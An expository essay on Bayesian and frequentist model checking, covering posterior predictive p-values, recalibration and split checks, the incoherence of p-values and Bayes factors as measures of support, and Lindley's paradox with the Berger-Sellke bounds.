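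In Gelman's second example, an analyst plans to check whether 1,000 values from a normal distribution are skewed, but 990 of them are missing. The analyst simulates the missing values from the fitted model and calculates the skewness of all 1,000. Since 99% of the values come from the model, the p-value will be close to 0.5 even if the ten real values are badly skewed. Gelman accepts that a u-value would be better in this case, and he recommends avoiding discrepancy variables that depend heavily on values supplied by the model.

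Greenland was not persuaded by the first example. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, he says a measurement of 500 would make him suspect a serious mistake in the prior or the data, such as a recording error. Gelman answers that the posterior is fine for future inferences. A model can predict well for groups already in the data but badly for new ones. For example, with thousands of patients from each of ten hospitals, a poor prior for the differences between hospitals hardly affects predictions for those ten, but it could ruin predictions for an eleventh.

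Gelman is right that the two checks concern different uses of a model. But he defends the first example by assuming that the measurement is correct. If someone typed 500 instead of 5.00, the posterior is concentrated around the wrong value, and a posterior predictive check on the same number can't reveal the error. Greenland suggests reporting a prior or recalibrated check alongside the posterior one, which would cover both uses.

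### Recalibrating by simulation

Hjort and colleagues turn the posterior predictive p-value into a u-value by treating it as a discrepancy variable. The analyst simulates many data sets from the prior and the model and calculates the posterior predictive p-value of each one. The u-value is the share of these p-values that are at or below the p-value of the real data. It is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the prior and model are correct and the p-values are continuous.

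Hjort and colleagues apply the argument to Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882. In their textbook, Gelman and others check whether the middle of the distribution is asymmetric, get a p-value of 0.26 from 200 simulations, and conclude that chance could easily explain any asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues got 0.208 from a million simulations, and they object that nobody can tell whether this is surprising without knowing how often the model produces values that low. They think a p-value of 0.28 could be extremely surprising in one problem and 0.06 unremarkable in another.

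The main drawback of recalibration is the computing time. If each p-value requires 1,000 replicated data sets and the recalibration uses 1,000 simulated experiments, the analyst needs a million replicated data sets and has to fit the model 1,000 more times. Even 1,000 replications per p-value may be too few. In Gelman's first example, nearly all the p-values lie between 0.48 and 0.52, but a p-value estimated from 1,000 replications has a standard error of 0.016. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes 250,000 replications for each p-value.

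Recalibration also requires a proper prior and makes the result depend on it. Hjort and colleagues show that for normal data with a normal prior on the mean, the recalibrated value in large samples depends only on how many prior standard deviations separate the true mean from the prior mean. They consider this an advantage because they want to test the prior and the model together. But Gelman's objection applies again when someone has chosen a wide prior just for convenience.

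*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) goes further and concludes that recalibrating afterwards gives no power to detect a bad fit. This is clearly true when the p-value is 0.5 for all data, since there are no differences to rescale, but it is too strong as a general rule. In Gelman's missing-data example, skewness in the ten real values moves the p-value slightly, and recalibration can magnify the change.

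### Holding out part of the data

Another remedy is to fit the model to some of the data and check it against the rest. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) does this with a single split. The analyst chooses the proportion of data to use for fitting, draws θ from the resulting posterior, simulates replacements for the held-out data, and compares R for the real and simulated held-out data. The only extra computation is fitting the model to a smaller data set.

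The earlier example of a normal distribution with a flat prior shows why this works. Suppose we fit the model to m measurements and hold out k. The model then predicts that the held-out mean will be normally distributed around the mean of the first group, with variance σ²/m + σ²/k. If the model is true, the difference between the two means has this variance, so the p-value is uniformly distributed instead of always being 0.5, as it was without the split.

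A p-value with a flat distribution isn't necessarily useful, however. If the measurements come from a skewed distribution with the right variance, the means of two large random groups will differ by about as much as the model predicts, so comparing them will rarely detect the skewness. The analyst still has to choose an R that is sensitive to the fault.

Splitting the data also reduces the power of the check. Suppose the data are 100 normal measurements whose true standard deviation is 20% larger than the model assumes. If R is the sum of squared distances from the sample mean, a check on all 100 measurements gives a p-value below 0.05 in about 83% of experiments, while a check on 50 held-out measurements does so in about 59%. Splitting has no benefit here, because the distribution of R doesn't depend on the mean and the ordinary posterior predictive p-value already has a flat distribution.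 The result of a split check also depends on which measurements are held out.

*LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) discusses an alternative that wastes less data. The analyst holds out each observation in turn and finds its position in the distribution predicted from all the others, so each fit uses nearly the full data set. But because the fits share almost all their data, the positions are not independent, and an ordinary test of whether they are uniformly distributed can be misleading.

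Commenting on Draper's analysis, Gelman and colleagues argue that splitting data into a part for fitting and a part for testing works best when there are many observations of the same kind. It is hard to divide a single brain scan so that both parts are relevant to the whole image. With the death rates, leaving out one influential age can change the fitted curve considerably.

Even with separate data for fitting and testing, the analyst has to decide what to replicate. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) studies a model that explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones. In large samples, the p-value is uniformly distributed if the replicated data use new values of the hidden variables, drawn from their prior, but generally not if they use values inferred from the data.

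### The strict Bayesian objection

Kass and Wasserman explain why an orthodox Bayesian would reject all these checks. On the orthodox view, every inference is a gamble, and the best gambles maximize expected gain. Apart from a few special cases, nobody has derived tail areas for hypothetical data from this principle. A posterior predictive p-value is a legitimate posterior probability, but it describes an event in a future experiment, and a small value is no reason under Bayes' theorem to abandon the model. An analyst who considers only one model has in effect given it a probability of 1, which no data can lower.

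Gelman and colleagues reply that orthodox inference is optimal only if the model is true, and they use replicated data to check that assumption. One can accept the likelihood principle without accepting a particular likelihood. They also point out that Jeffreys, who criticized tail areas, used one himself when checking an astronomical constant. He found a chi-square of 16.9 on 7 degrees of freedom, noted that it was beyond the 2% point, and wrote that this was "enough to arouse suspicion".

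An orthodox Bayesian could instead add more models to the list, each with its own prior. Draper thinks that people who check models do this implicitly, because any choice of R reflects some alternative. Gelman and colleagues admit that they looked at deaths at age 64, for example, because they suspected that the death rate might not keep accelerating. But a check lets the analyst test that suspicion before specifying the other possible shapes of the death-rate curve and a prior for them.

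The lack of an explicit alternative does limit what a check can justify. Draper notes that a p-value doesn't show whether a misfit matters for a particular decision. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman considers his philosophy close to Mayo's but admits it is underdeveloped. By Mayo's standard, a model gets no credit for passing a check it could hardly have failed, such as one whose p-value is always near 0.5. Gelman agrees that passing a check is not a reason to accept a model.

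Steven Lewis and Adrian Raftery suggest a compromise in their comment on the 1996 article. They would rarely reject a model outright when nothing better is available. They would use a failed check to guide them in building a new model, then compare it with the old one using a Bayes factor. This uses each method for a task it suits, but the analyst eventually runs out of time or ideas and has to settle on a final model. Gelman and colleagues think that this model needs checking too, because the analyst's conclusions will depend on it.

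## Whether p-values are incoherent as measures of support

Scientists often treat a large p-value as support for a hypothesis and a small one as a lack of support. Schervish (1996), in *P Values*, showed that this can give a claim less support than a narrower claim that implies it. For example, the same measurement can give a larger p-value for the claim that a mean is between −0.5 and 0.5 than for the claim that it is between −0.82 and 0.52. This is incoherent because any mean in the first range is also in the second, so anything that supports the narrower claim should support the wider one at least as much.

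Schervish calls a measure of support coherent if H′ has at least as much support as H whenever H implies H′. He adapted the condition from K. R. Gabriel's 1969 work on testing several hypotheses at once, in which anyone who rejects H′ must also reject H.

### Interval hypotheses about a normal mean

Suppose x is a single measurement from a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and a standard deviation of 1. Textbooks explain how to test whether μ is exactly 0.5 or at most 0.5, but rarely how to test whether it lies between two values a and b. The standard test for an interval looks at how far x is from the interval's midpoint. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that far from the midpoint if μ is at one end of the interval. (Both ends give the same answer.) If x is above the midpoint, the formula is

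p = Φ(b − x) + Φ(a − x)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ = b, Φ(b − x) is the probability of a result above x, and Φ(a − x) is the probability of a result equally far from the midpoint on the other side. If x is below the midpoint, the signs inside the brackets are reversed.

In Schervish's example, x is 2.18. For the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, results above 2.18 or below −2.18 count as at least as extreme. The interval from −0.82 to 0.52 has its midpoint at −0.15, so results above 2.18 or below −2.48 count. The table also shows a point hypothesis and a one-sided hypothesis.

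| Hypothesis | Probability of a result above 2.18 | Probability of a result as far out on the other side | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5 | 0.0465 | 0.0465 | 0.0930 |
| μ from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.0465 | 0.0037 | 0.0502 |
| μ from −0.82 to 0.52 | 0.0485 | 0.0013 | 0.0498 |
| μ at most 0.52 | 0.0485 | 0 | 0.0485 |

Each hypothesis implies the one below it, so a coherent measure of support would never fall as we go down the table, but the p-value falls at every step.

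The third column shows why. If μ is exactly 0.5, a result of −1.18 is as surprising as 2.18, so very low results also count as extreme. As the hypothesis expands to include lower values of μ, fewer low results count as extreme, and under the one-sided hypothesis none do. Widening the interval from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.82, 0.52] adds 0.0020 to the probability on the near side, because 0.52 is closer to the data than 0.5, but removes 0.0023 on the far side, so the p-value falls.

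The difference between 0.0502 and 0.0498 hardly matters in practice. Tests of the two intervals at the 5% level contradict each other only if x is between about 2.178 and 2.182. The fall from 0.0930 to 0.0502 is much larger, but some statisticians would say that a point hypothesis and a one-sided hypothesis are too different to compare. Schervish answered this objection with intervals, because an interval becomes a point if we bring its ends together and a one-sided hypothesis if we move one end to infinity, and the p-value changes smoothly all the way.

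### Contradictory verdicts

Schervish found a real example in a lawsuit that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought against the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The plaintiff's statistician tried to explain to a judge why a one-sided test, with a p-value of 0.037, was better than a two-sided test, with a p-value of 0.074. If there was no difference in treatment, there was no disadvantage. Yet at the 5% level, the court would reject "no disadvantage" but not "no difference".

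*Coherent Hypothesis Testing* (Fossaluza, Izbicki and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example about an election that goes to a second round unless a candidate wins more than half the votes. In a poll of 1,500 voters, 784 choose the first candidate, 711 the second and 5 the third. The hypothesis that no candidate has a majority has a p-value of 0.084. It implies that the first candidate doesn't have a majority, but that second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.042. An analyst using the 5% level would conclude that the first candidate will win outright, but could not rule out a second round.

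In these examples the narrower hypothesis has about twice the p-value of the broader one, but the discrepancy can be far larger. In another example from Fossaluza and colleagues, a component's lifetime follows an exponential distribution, and its failure rate should be between 1 and 2. One component fails after 0.7 units of time. The p-value is 0.503 for the hypothesis that the rate is at most 1, but only 0.0068 for the broader hypothesis that the rate is at most 1 or at least 2.

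The most powerful test of the broader hypothesis rejects it when the lifetime falls in a narrow band around 0.693. A p-value of 0.0068 is the probability of a lifetime between about 0.686 and 0.700 if the rate is 1 or 2. That probability is small only because the band is narrow, and it is at most 0.0073 for any rate within the specification. The result is therefore almost as likely when the component fails the specification as when it meets it, so it is hardly any evidence against the hypothesis.

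### Two attempts to rescue the interpretation

Schervish considered whether p-values could measure support on a separate scale for each hypothesis. We could then compare p-values for the same hypothesis across different data, but not p-values for different hypotheses. This avoids the contradiction but makes p-values hard to use. If x is 2.7, the p-value is 0.0718 for "μ is 0.9" and 0.0446 for "μ is at most 1". Since the first claim implies the second, 0.0718 on one scale would have to mean no more support than 0.0446 on the other. The judge in Richmond had two hypotheses and one set of data, so separate scales would not have helped.

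He also considered whether a p-value might penalize a hypothesis for including values that fit the data badly. The interval from −0.82 to 0.52 includes values farther from 2.18 than any in the narrower interval. But p-values don't penalize such values consistently. Suppose x comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown limit θ, and x is 3. The p-value is 0.75 both for the hypothesis that θ is between 4 and 5 and for the hypothesis that θ is between 4 and 100, although a limit of 100 would rarely give a value as low as 3. Even if the penalty were consistent, a low score would show only that a hypothesis included some poor values, and the hypothesis might also include very good ones.

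### Posterior probabilities and Bayes factors

Posterior probabilities are coherent because they are additive. If H implies H′, the probability of H′ is the probability of H plus the probability of whatever else H′ allows, so H′ can't be less probable than H.

With a flat prior for μ, the posterior probabilities in Schervish's example come from the same tail areas as the p-values. The posterior for μ is normal with mean 2.18 and standard deviation 1, so the probability that μ is between a and b is

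Φ(b − x) − Φ(a − x)

This is the p-value formula with a minus sign instead of a plus. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 has a posterior probability of 0.0465 − 0.0037 = 0.043, and the interval from −0.82 to 0.52 has 0.0485 − 0.0013 = 0.047. Moving the lower end away from the data now raises the result, as it should.

However, Lavine and Schervish (1999) showed in *Bayes Factors: What They Are and What They Are Not* that Bayes factors are incoherent as measures of support in the same way as p-values. The following example shows this with three models.

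Suppose a patient has exactly one of three infections. The prior probabilities are 0.1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C. A test is positive for every patient with A, 1% of patients with B and 10% of patients with C. Among 1,000 such patients, we would expect these positive results:

| Infection | Patients | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 800 | 8 |
| C | 100 | 10 |

The test is positive for 18 of the 900 patients without A, or 2%, so a positive result has a Bayes factor of 1 / 0.02 = 50 in favor of A. Among the 900 patients with A or B, 108 test positive, or 12%, compared with 10% of those with C. The Bayes factor in favor of "A or B" is therefore 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2. Every patient with A has "A or B", yet the Bayes factor for A is more than 40 times the Bayes factor for "A or B".

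Both numbers are correct. The positive test raises the probability of A from 10% to 85%, but it raises the probability of "A or B" only from 90% to 92%, because B, which was the most likely before the test, becomes much less likely. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* quotes Lavine and Schervish's conclusion that a Bayes factor measures "the change in the odds in favor of the hypothesis".

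"Support" can therefore mean how probable a hypothesis is now or how much the data have changed its probability. Schervish's condition, that a broader hypothesis must have at least as much support as a narrower one, is right for the first meaning. If A and B need the same treatment, for example, a doctor deciding whether to give it needs the 92% probability that the patient has one or the other. But the condition can't hold for the second meaning. It is certain from the start that the patient has A, B or C, so no test can make this more probable. If "A, B or C" had to get at least as much support as A, no test could support A.

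Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, also treat evidence as a change in belief, but they prefer to measure the change by dividing the posterior probability by the prior. This ratio is 8.5 for A and 1.02 for "A or B", so it is incoherent too. But they don't think the ratio's size shows how strong the evidence is, and they use posterior probabilities for that.

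Analysts can also produce incoherent "posterior probabilities" by choosing their priors carelessly. *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses* (2026) discusses hypotheses about the order of several effects. Suppose a researcher predicts the exact order of five drugs' effects, and all 120 orders are equally probable beforehand. If the data raise the probability of the predicted order to 0.6, the Bayes factor for that order over the model that allows any order is 0.6 × 120 = 72. A researcher who gives these two hypotheses equal prior probabilities would then report posterior probabilities of 72/73 for the predicted order and 1/73 for "any order". This calculation treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, although the first implies the second. If the predicted order starts with 1/120 of the unrestricted model's prior probability, its posterior probability can't be higher than the unrestricted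 model's.

### Taking the largest p-value

Greenland doesn't dispute Schervish's arithmetic but attributes the problem to the search for the most powerful test, which statisticians use to derive the interval formula. This search produces a decision p-value, which need not describe a single data set sensibly. For example, if the interval runs from −1 to 1 and x is exactly 1, the p-value is 0.52, even though the hypothesis includes μ = 1, which fits the data perfectly.

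For a divergence p-value, Greenland calculates the usual two-sided p-value for every value of μ in the interval and takes the largest. When x is outside the interval, the largest is at the end nearest x. In Schervish's example it is 0.093 for the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 and 0.097 for the wider one. Adding values of μ can't lower the maximum, so this method is always coherent. The standard formula instead averages the p-values at the two ends, so a distant end can lower the result.

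Schervish had already considered this method in 1996. He agreed that it was coherent but called it "not particularly useful", because any interval that contains x gets a p-value of 1. If x is 2.18, the claims that μ is between 2 and 3, between −100 and 100, and exactly 2.18 all get a p-value of 1, though nobody would say that one measurement supports them equally.

Greenland answers that the p-value measures compatibility rather than support, and that the data don't conflict with any of the three claims. This is a good defense of the largest p-value, but it means accepting Schervish's main conclusion that p-values don't measure support.

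The method also has a drawback when used as a test. If μ is well inside the interval, the p-value approaches 1 as the sample grows, so its distribution is far from uniform when the hypothesis is true. Greenland calculates that in his interval examples this p-value is at most twice the standard one, a difference of one bit of information, but that this could reduce a test's power from 80% to 71%. In the Richmond case, the largest two-sided p-value for "no disadvantage" would be 0.074, the same as for "no difference". This would remove the contradiction, but the plaintiff's result would no longer be significant.

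Besides the search for the most powerful test, incoherence can come from comparing distances with different distributions. Suppose two measurements, each with a standard error of 1, come out at 2.0 and 0.5. For the hypothesis that both true values are zero, chi-square is 4.25 on 2 degrees of freedom, and p is 0.12. For the broader hypothesis that the first true value is zero, chi-square is 4.00 on 1 degree of freedom, and p is 0.046. The distances are coherent, since the data are closer to the broader hypothesis, but that hypothesis has the smaller p-value because the analyst compares its distance with a different distribution.

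Fossaluza and colleagues found this problem in a study of whether a gene contributes to methamphetamine use disorder. If two groups have the same proportions of each genotype (AA, AB and BB), they must also have the same proportions of the two variants, A and B. But ordinary likelihood-ratio tests, which also measure how far the data are from a hypothesis, gave a higher p-value for equal genotypes (0.152) than for equal variants (0.069). The Bayes factors were even more contradictory. Compared with a model with neither restriction, they were 6.63 for equal genotypes and 0.28 for equal variants, so they favored the first hypothesis and counted against the second, which follows from the first.

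Taking the largest p-value also solves this problem, if the analyst compares every possible combination of true values with the same distribution. In the example with two measurements, the p-values become 0.12 and 0.14. But this triples the p-value for the broader hypothesis, so the loss of information can exceed one bit. For the genetic data, Fossaluza and colleagues report that a coherent measure devised by Alexandre Patriota gives 0.444 for equal genotypes and 0.503 for equal variants. The second figure is about seven times the original p-value. Greenland says Patriota's measure often equals the divergence p-value.

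### Tests that are coherent by construction

Fossaluza and colleagues show that a set of tests is coherent only if it is equivalent to rejecting every hypothesis whose support, on some coherent measure, falls below a common cutoff. This rule gives coherent tests because if H implies H′, then H has no more support than H′, so whenever H′ falls below the cutoff, H does too. Posterior probability can serve as the measure. So can the highest likelihood of any parameter value in the hypothesis, since adding more values can't lower that maximum.

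Hansen and Rice (2023), in *Coherent Tests for Interval Null Hypotheses*, start from Bayesian decision theory, in which the analyst chooses the verdict with the lowest expected loss. They find simple conditions under which tests of intervals are coherent. They also derive frequentist criteria that give coherent tests when the analyst holds them at a fixed level. A frequentist can therefore have coherent tests of intervals, but has to control something other than the usual error rate, which is the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis.

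Bayesian tests can also be incoherent. For the component that failed after 0.7 units of time, Fossaluza and colleagues use an exponential prior for the failure rate. The posterior probability is 0.507 that the rate is at most 1, and 0.654 that it is outside the specification. Suppose an analyst accepts the first hypothesis if its probability is at least 0.5, but accepts the second only if its probability is at least 0.8, because wrongly accepting it would be four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. The analyst then accepts that the rate is at most 1 but rejects the claim that it is outside the specification.

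These verdicts contradict each other as statements of belief, but they may be sensible as actions. The first might lead to another inspection and the second to scrapping a batch, and someone who is 65% sure of a fault could reasonably order the inspection without scrapping the batch. Coherence matters more for reports of what the data show than for choices with different consequences.

Posterior probabilities also fail some stricter requirements. *Logical coherence in Bayesian simultaneous three-way hypothesis tests* (2022) considers tests that can accept a hypothesis, reject it or leave it undecided. One requirement is that anyone who accepts two hypotheses must also accept that both are true. Accepting every hypothesis with a probability above 0.95 violates this requirement. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, we would accept that each ticket will lose, but we couldn't accept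 that they will all lose. The paper shows that Bayesian tests with a different loss function satisfy all its requirements.

The conflict between power and coherence reappears with e-values, a newer measure of evidence against a hypothesis. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, like the payoff from a $1 bet that isn't expected to make money. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, report that some e-values are coherent and others are not. In one coherent type, the denominator is the highest likelihood that the hypothesis gives to the data. Broadening the hypothesis can't lower that likelihood, so the evidence against the broader hypothesis can't be greater. The type that tends to grow fastest when a particular alternative is true is not coherent.

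### Do p-values measure evidence at all?

*P-values don't measure evidence* (Lavine, 2024) argues from several examples against the common claim in the statistical literature that p-values measure evidence. Greenland replies that these examples use decision p-values and judge evidence by likelihoods. He doesn't think any single number can capture evidence.

Incoherence alone doesn't establish Lavine's conclusion. It would also disqualify Bayes factors, which many critics of p-values recommend, and it doesn't apply to the largest p-value over an interval. To rule out every kind of p-value, a critic needs another premise, such as that evidence must compare how well rival hypotheses predict the data. Bayesians accept that premise, and Greenland rejects it. Chugg and colleagues list coherence as one of 21 properties that statisticians have wanted from a measure of evidence, and none of the measures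 they compare has all 21.

Schervish's examples show that a ranking of hypotheses by their ordinary p-values should not be treated as a ranking by support. This applies to a researcher comparing p-values for several possible effect sizes as well as to a court. But the examples don't undermine the error rate of any individual test. If μ is between −0.82 and 0.52, a 5% test of that hypothesis will reject it at most 5% of the time, regardless of the result of a test of a narrower interval.

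Both p-values in the Richmond case can likewise be correct, because they are based on different definitions of an extreme result. The judge had to decide on non-statistical grounds which one was relevant to the law.

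## How far p-values and posterior probabilities disagree

In principle, a p-value can accompany any posterior probability, but with the priors that analysts usually choose, the gap is more predictable. It is widest when the prior puts a lump of probability on a single value, such as an effect of exactly zero. A hypothesis with a p-value of 0.05 can then easily have a posterior probability of 0.3, 0.6 or even 0.94. Without a lump, the two numbers are often close. Casella and Berger, in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, showed in 1987 that they can be equal when the hypothesis is one-sided, such as "the effect is at most zero". In the same issue of the journal, Berger and Sellke argued that they are irreconcilable for point hypotheses. (Casella's co-author was Roger Berger, and Sellke's was James Berger.)

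### Lindley's paradox

Statisticians call the most extreme disagreement Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley's 1957 paper, although Jeffreys had described it in 1939. Suppose n independent measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ. The hypothesis being tested is that μ is exactly zero, and its prior probability is one half. If μ is not zero, its prior is normal, centered on zero, with standard deviation σ.

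Let t be the distance of the sample average from zero in standard errors. The two-sided p-value depends only on t, and it is 0.05 when t is 1.96. To find the posterior probability, we compare how well the two hypotheses predict the average:

- If μ is zero, the average is normal with mean zero and variance σ²/n.
- If μ is not zero, the average is normal with mean zero and variance σ²/n + σ², because μ itself is uncertain.

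Dividing the first density by the second gives the Bayes factor in favor of zero:

B = √(1 + n) × exp(−(t²/2) × n/(n + 1))

With equal priors, the posterior probability that μ is zero is B/(1 + B).

| Measurements | Average that gives p = 0.05 | Posterior for μ = 0 if p = 0.05 | If p = 0.01 | If p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62σ | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.20σ | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
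| 1,000 | 0.062σ | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.020σ | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

With 100 or more measurements, a result that is just significant at the 5% level makes this analyst more confident that μ is zero.

The second column helps explain why. If p stays at 0.05, the average has to move closer to zero as n grows. Only values of μ between zero and twice the average fit the data better than zero does. With 10 measurements, 39% of the alternative's prior is in that range, but with 10,000 measurements only 1.6% is, and nearly all the rest is on values that fit far worse than zero does. So with 10,000 measurements, an average 1.96 standard errors from zero fits "μ is zero" poorly but fits the alternative much worse. The probability density of that average is about 5.8/σ if μ is zero and 0.4/σ under the alternative, which gives a Bayes factor of 14.7.

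The prior's width matters as much as the sample size. James Dickey and John Pratt, commenting on the 1987 articles, pointed out that n enters the formula only through the ratio of the prior variance to the variance of the average. An analyst with 100 measurements and a prior ten times as wide would therefore also get 0.94. If the width increases without limit, the posterior probability that the true value is zero approaches 1 whatever the data. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, therefore reads the paradox partly as a warning to Bayesians about using improper priors in tests.

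Despite the paradox, the two methods can agree in large samples. If μ were 0.1σ, 10,000 measurements would typically give a t of about 10, and both methods would reject zero decisively. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to resonance searches* (2019) found similar agreement in the ATLAS experiment's data on the Higgs boson, where both the p-value and the posterior probability for background alone were extremely close to zero.

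Even in the last row of the table, the practical disagreement is small. Both analysts could agree that μ is between 0 and 0.04σ. They disagree about whether μ is exactly zero, which matters a great deal for some physical theories but not for most medical treatments.

I. J. Good, another commentator, suggested correcting p-values for sample size by multiplying them by √(n/100), up to a maximum of one half. A p-value of 0.05 from 10,000 measurements would then become 0.5. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) changes the prior instead, and shows that the Bayes factor stops depending on n if the priors express complete indifference to the sample size. Such priors are reasonable for someone with no idea how large the effect might be, but someone who expects an effect of about σ has no reason to expect a smaller one just because the sample is large.

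### The lowest posterior probability of a point hypothesis

The figures in the table depend on one particular prior, so a critic could attribute the disagreement to that choice. Berger and Sellke therefore looked for the lowest posterior probability the point hypothesis could have under any prior in a given class. They kept its prior probability at one half and varied how they spread the other half over the alternatives.

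| Priors allowed under the alternative | Prior that gives the lowest posterior | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Everything on the observed average | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.0044 |
| Symmetric around zero | Half on the observed average, half on its mirror image | 0.227 | 0.068 | 0.0088 |
| Symmetric, and never rising away from zero | Flat between two limits | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
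| Normal, centered on zero | Width matched to the data | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.024 |

These limits don't depend on the sample size. (The second row's prior is a very close approximation.) The first row is unreasonably generous to the alternative, because the analyst chooses the prior after seeing the data to make the point hypothesis as improbable as possible. The earlier comparison of a fair coin with one that has a 0.75 chance of heads, after 15 heads in 20 tosses, was just as generous. Even so, the first row's limit of 0.128 is more than twice the p-value. The limit in the third row, which Berger and Sellke consider a reasonable standard of objectivity, is nearly six times the p-value. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage found most of these results in 1963, but statisticians largely ignored them.

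A p-value of 0.05 can still yield a posterior probability of 0.05 if the point hypothesis starts with a low prior probability. In *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, Berger and Delampady (1987) calculated that, with priors from the third row, this probability would have to be 0.11 or less, so most of the case against the hypothesis would come from its low prior probability.

Lower limits can show that evidence is weak but not that it is strong, because the posterior probability may be well above the limit. For p = 0.001, the lower limit in the third row is 0.018, but the prior in Lindley's paradox gives a posterior probability of 0.31 with 10,000 measurements.

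### A bound that needs only the p-value

In 2001 Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published a simple formula that gives nearly the same limits as the third row. It starts from the p-value instead of the full data. An exact p-value has a flat distribution if the hypothesis is true. Suppose that under the alternative its density is

f(p) = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

This curve falls as p rises, so small p-values are more common than large ones, and a smaller κ concentrates them more strongly near zero. To be as generous as possible to the alternative, we choose the κ that makes f(p) largest for the p-value we observed. The logarithm of f(p) is ln κ + (κ − 1) ln p, and its slope with respect to κ is 1/κ + ln p. The slope is zero at κ = −1/ln p, where f(p) equals 1/(−e·p·ln p). The Bayes factor in favor of the hypothesis under test is 1/f(p), so

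B ≥ −e·p·ln(p), for p below 1/e (about 0.37)

For p = 0.05, the bound is 0.41, so with equal priors the posterior probability is at least 0.29. For p = 0.01, the bound is 0.125 and the posterior probability is at least 0.11.

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger proved the bound for a wider family of alternatives than the one above, but not for every alternative. Their proof requires that, if p is below some value c, the chance that it is also below c/2 (or any other fixed fraction of c) does not fall as c gets smaller. An alternative that puts all its probability on the observed average violates this condition, which is why the first row of the table can reach 0.128.

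### One-sided hypotheses

Now suppose the hypothesis is that μ is at most zero, and the prior for μ is a single normal distribution centered on zero with standard deviation τ. The hypothesis again has a prior probability of one half, but there is no lump. Its posterior probability is

P(μ ≤ 0 | D) = Φ(−Ct), where C² = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

and the one-sided p-value is Φ(−t). Since C is always below 1, the posterior probability is above the p-value whenever t is positive, and it approaches the p-value as the prior gets wider. The lowest posterior probability that normal priors allow therefore equals p.

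Casella and Berger proved the same result for all symmetric priors with a single peak. It holds for a measurement with a symmetric distribution, as long as a larger measurement always favors larger values of μ over smaller ones. If the prior can have more than one peak, the posterior probability can be even lower. Suppose μ must be either 10 standard errors above zero or 10 below, with equal probability. An average 1.96 standard errors above zero then makes the negative value practically impossible, although the p-value is 0.025.

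Here, a larger sample brings the posterior probability closer to the p-value. If τ equals σ and the one-sided p-value is 0.025, the posterior probability is 0.031 with 10 measurements and 0.026 with 100. In Lindley's paradox, a larger sample instead increases the difference between them.

Another commentator, Carl Morris, showed that a one-sided hypothesis doesn't guarantee close agreement. He imagined an election in which each party's candidates had always received between 40% and 60% of the vote. He therefore gave one candidate's support a normal prior with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. He considered three polls, each with a one-sided p-value of about 0.02 for the hypothesis that the candidate is not ahead.

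In reply, Berger and Sellke applied the same numbers to an experiment in which each pair of patients shows which of two new treatments is better. They gave a prior probability of one half to the hypothesis that the treatments are equally good, and spread the other half according to Morris's prior.

| Result | Posterior that the candidate is not ahead | Posterior that the treatments are equally good |
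|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 0.204 | 0.436 |
| 115 of 200 | 0.047 | 0.302 |
| 1,046 of 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.387 |

The poll of 20 is weak evidence because 15 supporters would be surprising even for a candidate who was ahead. If true support were 55%, a poll of 20 would find at least 15 supporters only about 6% of the time. Morris concluded that p-values are close to posterior probabilities when a study has good power to detect effects of a plausible size. In the last row, his conclusion holds for the election but not for the treatments. With 2,000 pairs, the experiment would almost certainly detect a true rate of 55%, but the posterior probability of no difference is still 0.387.

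### What the lump changes

To isolate the effect of the lump, we can remove it from the example with 100 measurements and p = 0.05, leaving a normal prior for μ with standard deviation σ. The probability that μ is within 0.01σ of zero is then 0.8% before the data and 1.2% afterwards, so values this close to zero become 1.5 times as probable. The Bayes factor in Lindley's paradox for 100 measurements is also 1.5. With the lump, the factor is the same, but it applies to a prior probability of 50%, which rises to 60%.

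An analyst without a lump would hardly notice the rise from 0.8% to 1.2%, and would be more interested in the 97% probability that μ is positive. Both analysts have learned that values near zero fit the data better than the average value under the alternative does, but they gave those values different prior probabilities.

Casella and Berger argue that a lump of one half at zero is not impartial. Suppose the hypothesis is that μ is at most zero, its prior probability is one half, and the sample average is positive. The analyst can spread that half over zero and the negative values in any way. Putting all of it at zero gives the hypothesis its highest posterior probability, because zero is the permitted value closest to the data.

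Berger and Sellke reply that people often do find values near zero especially plausible. Someone testing whether vitamin C helps with colds should take seriously the possibility that it does almost nothing. Spreading that belief evenly over all harmful effects would be wrong, since few people think vitamin C makes colds much worse. They admit that an effect of exactly zero is rarely realistic, and treat the lump as an approximation to a narrow interval around zero. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) likewise notes that spreading the lump over a small interval does not materially change the paradox.

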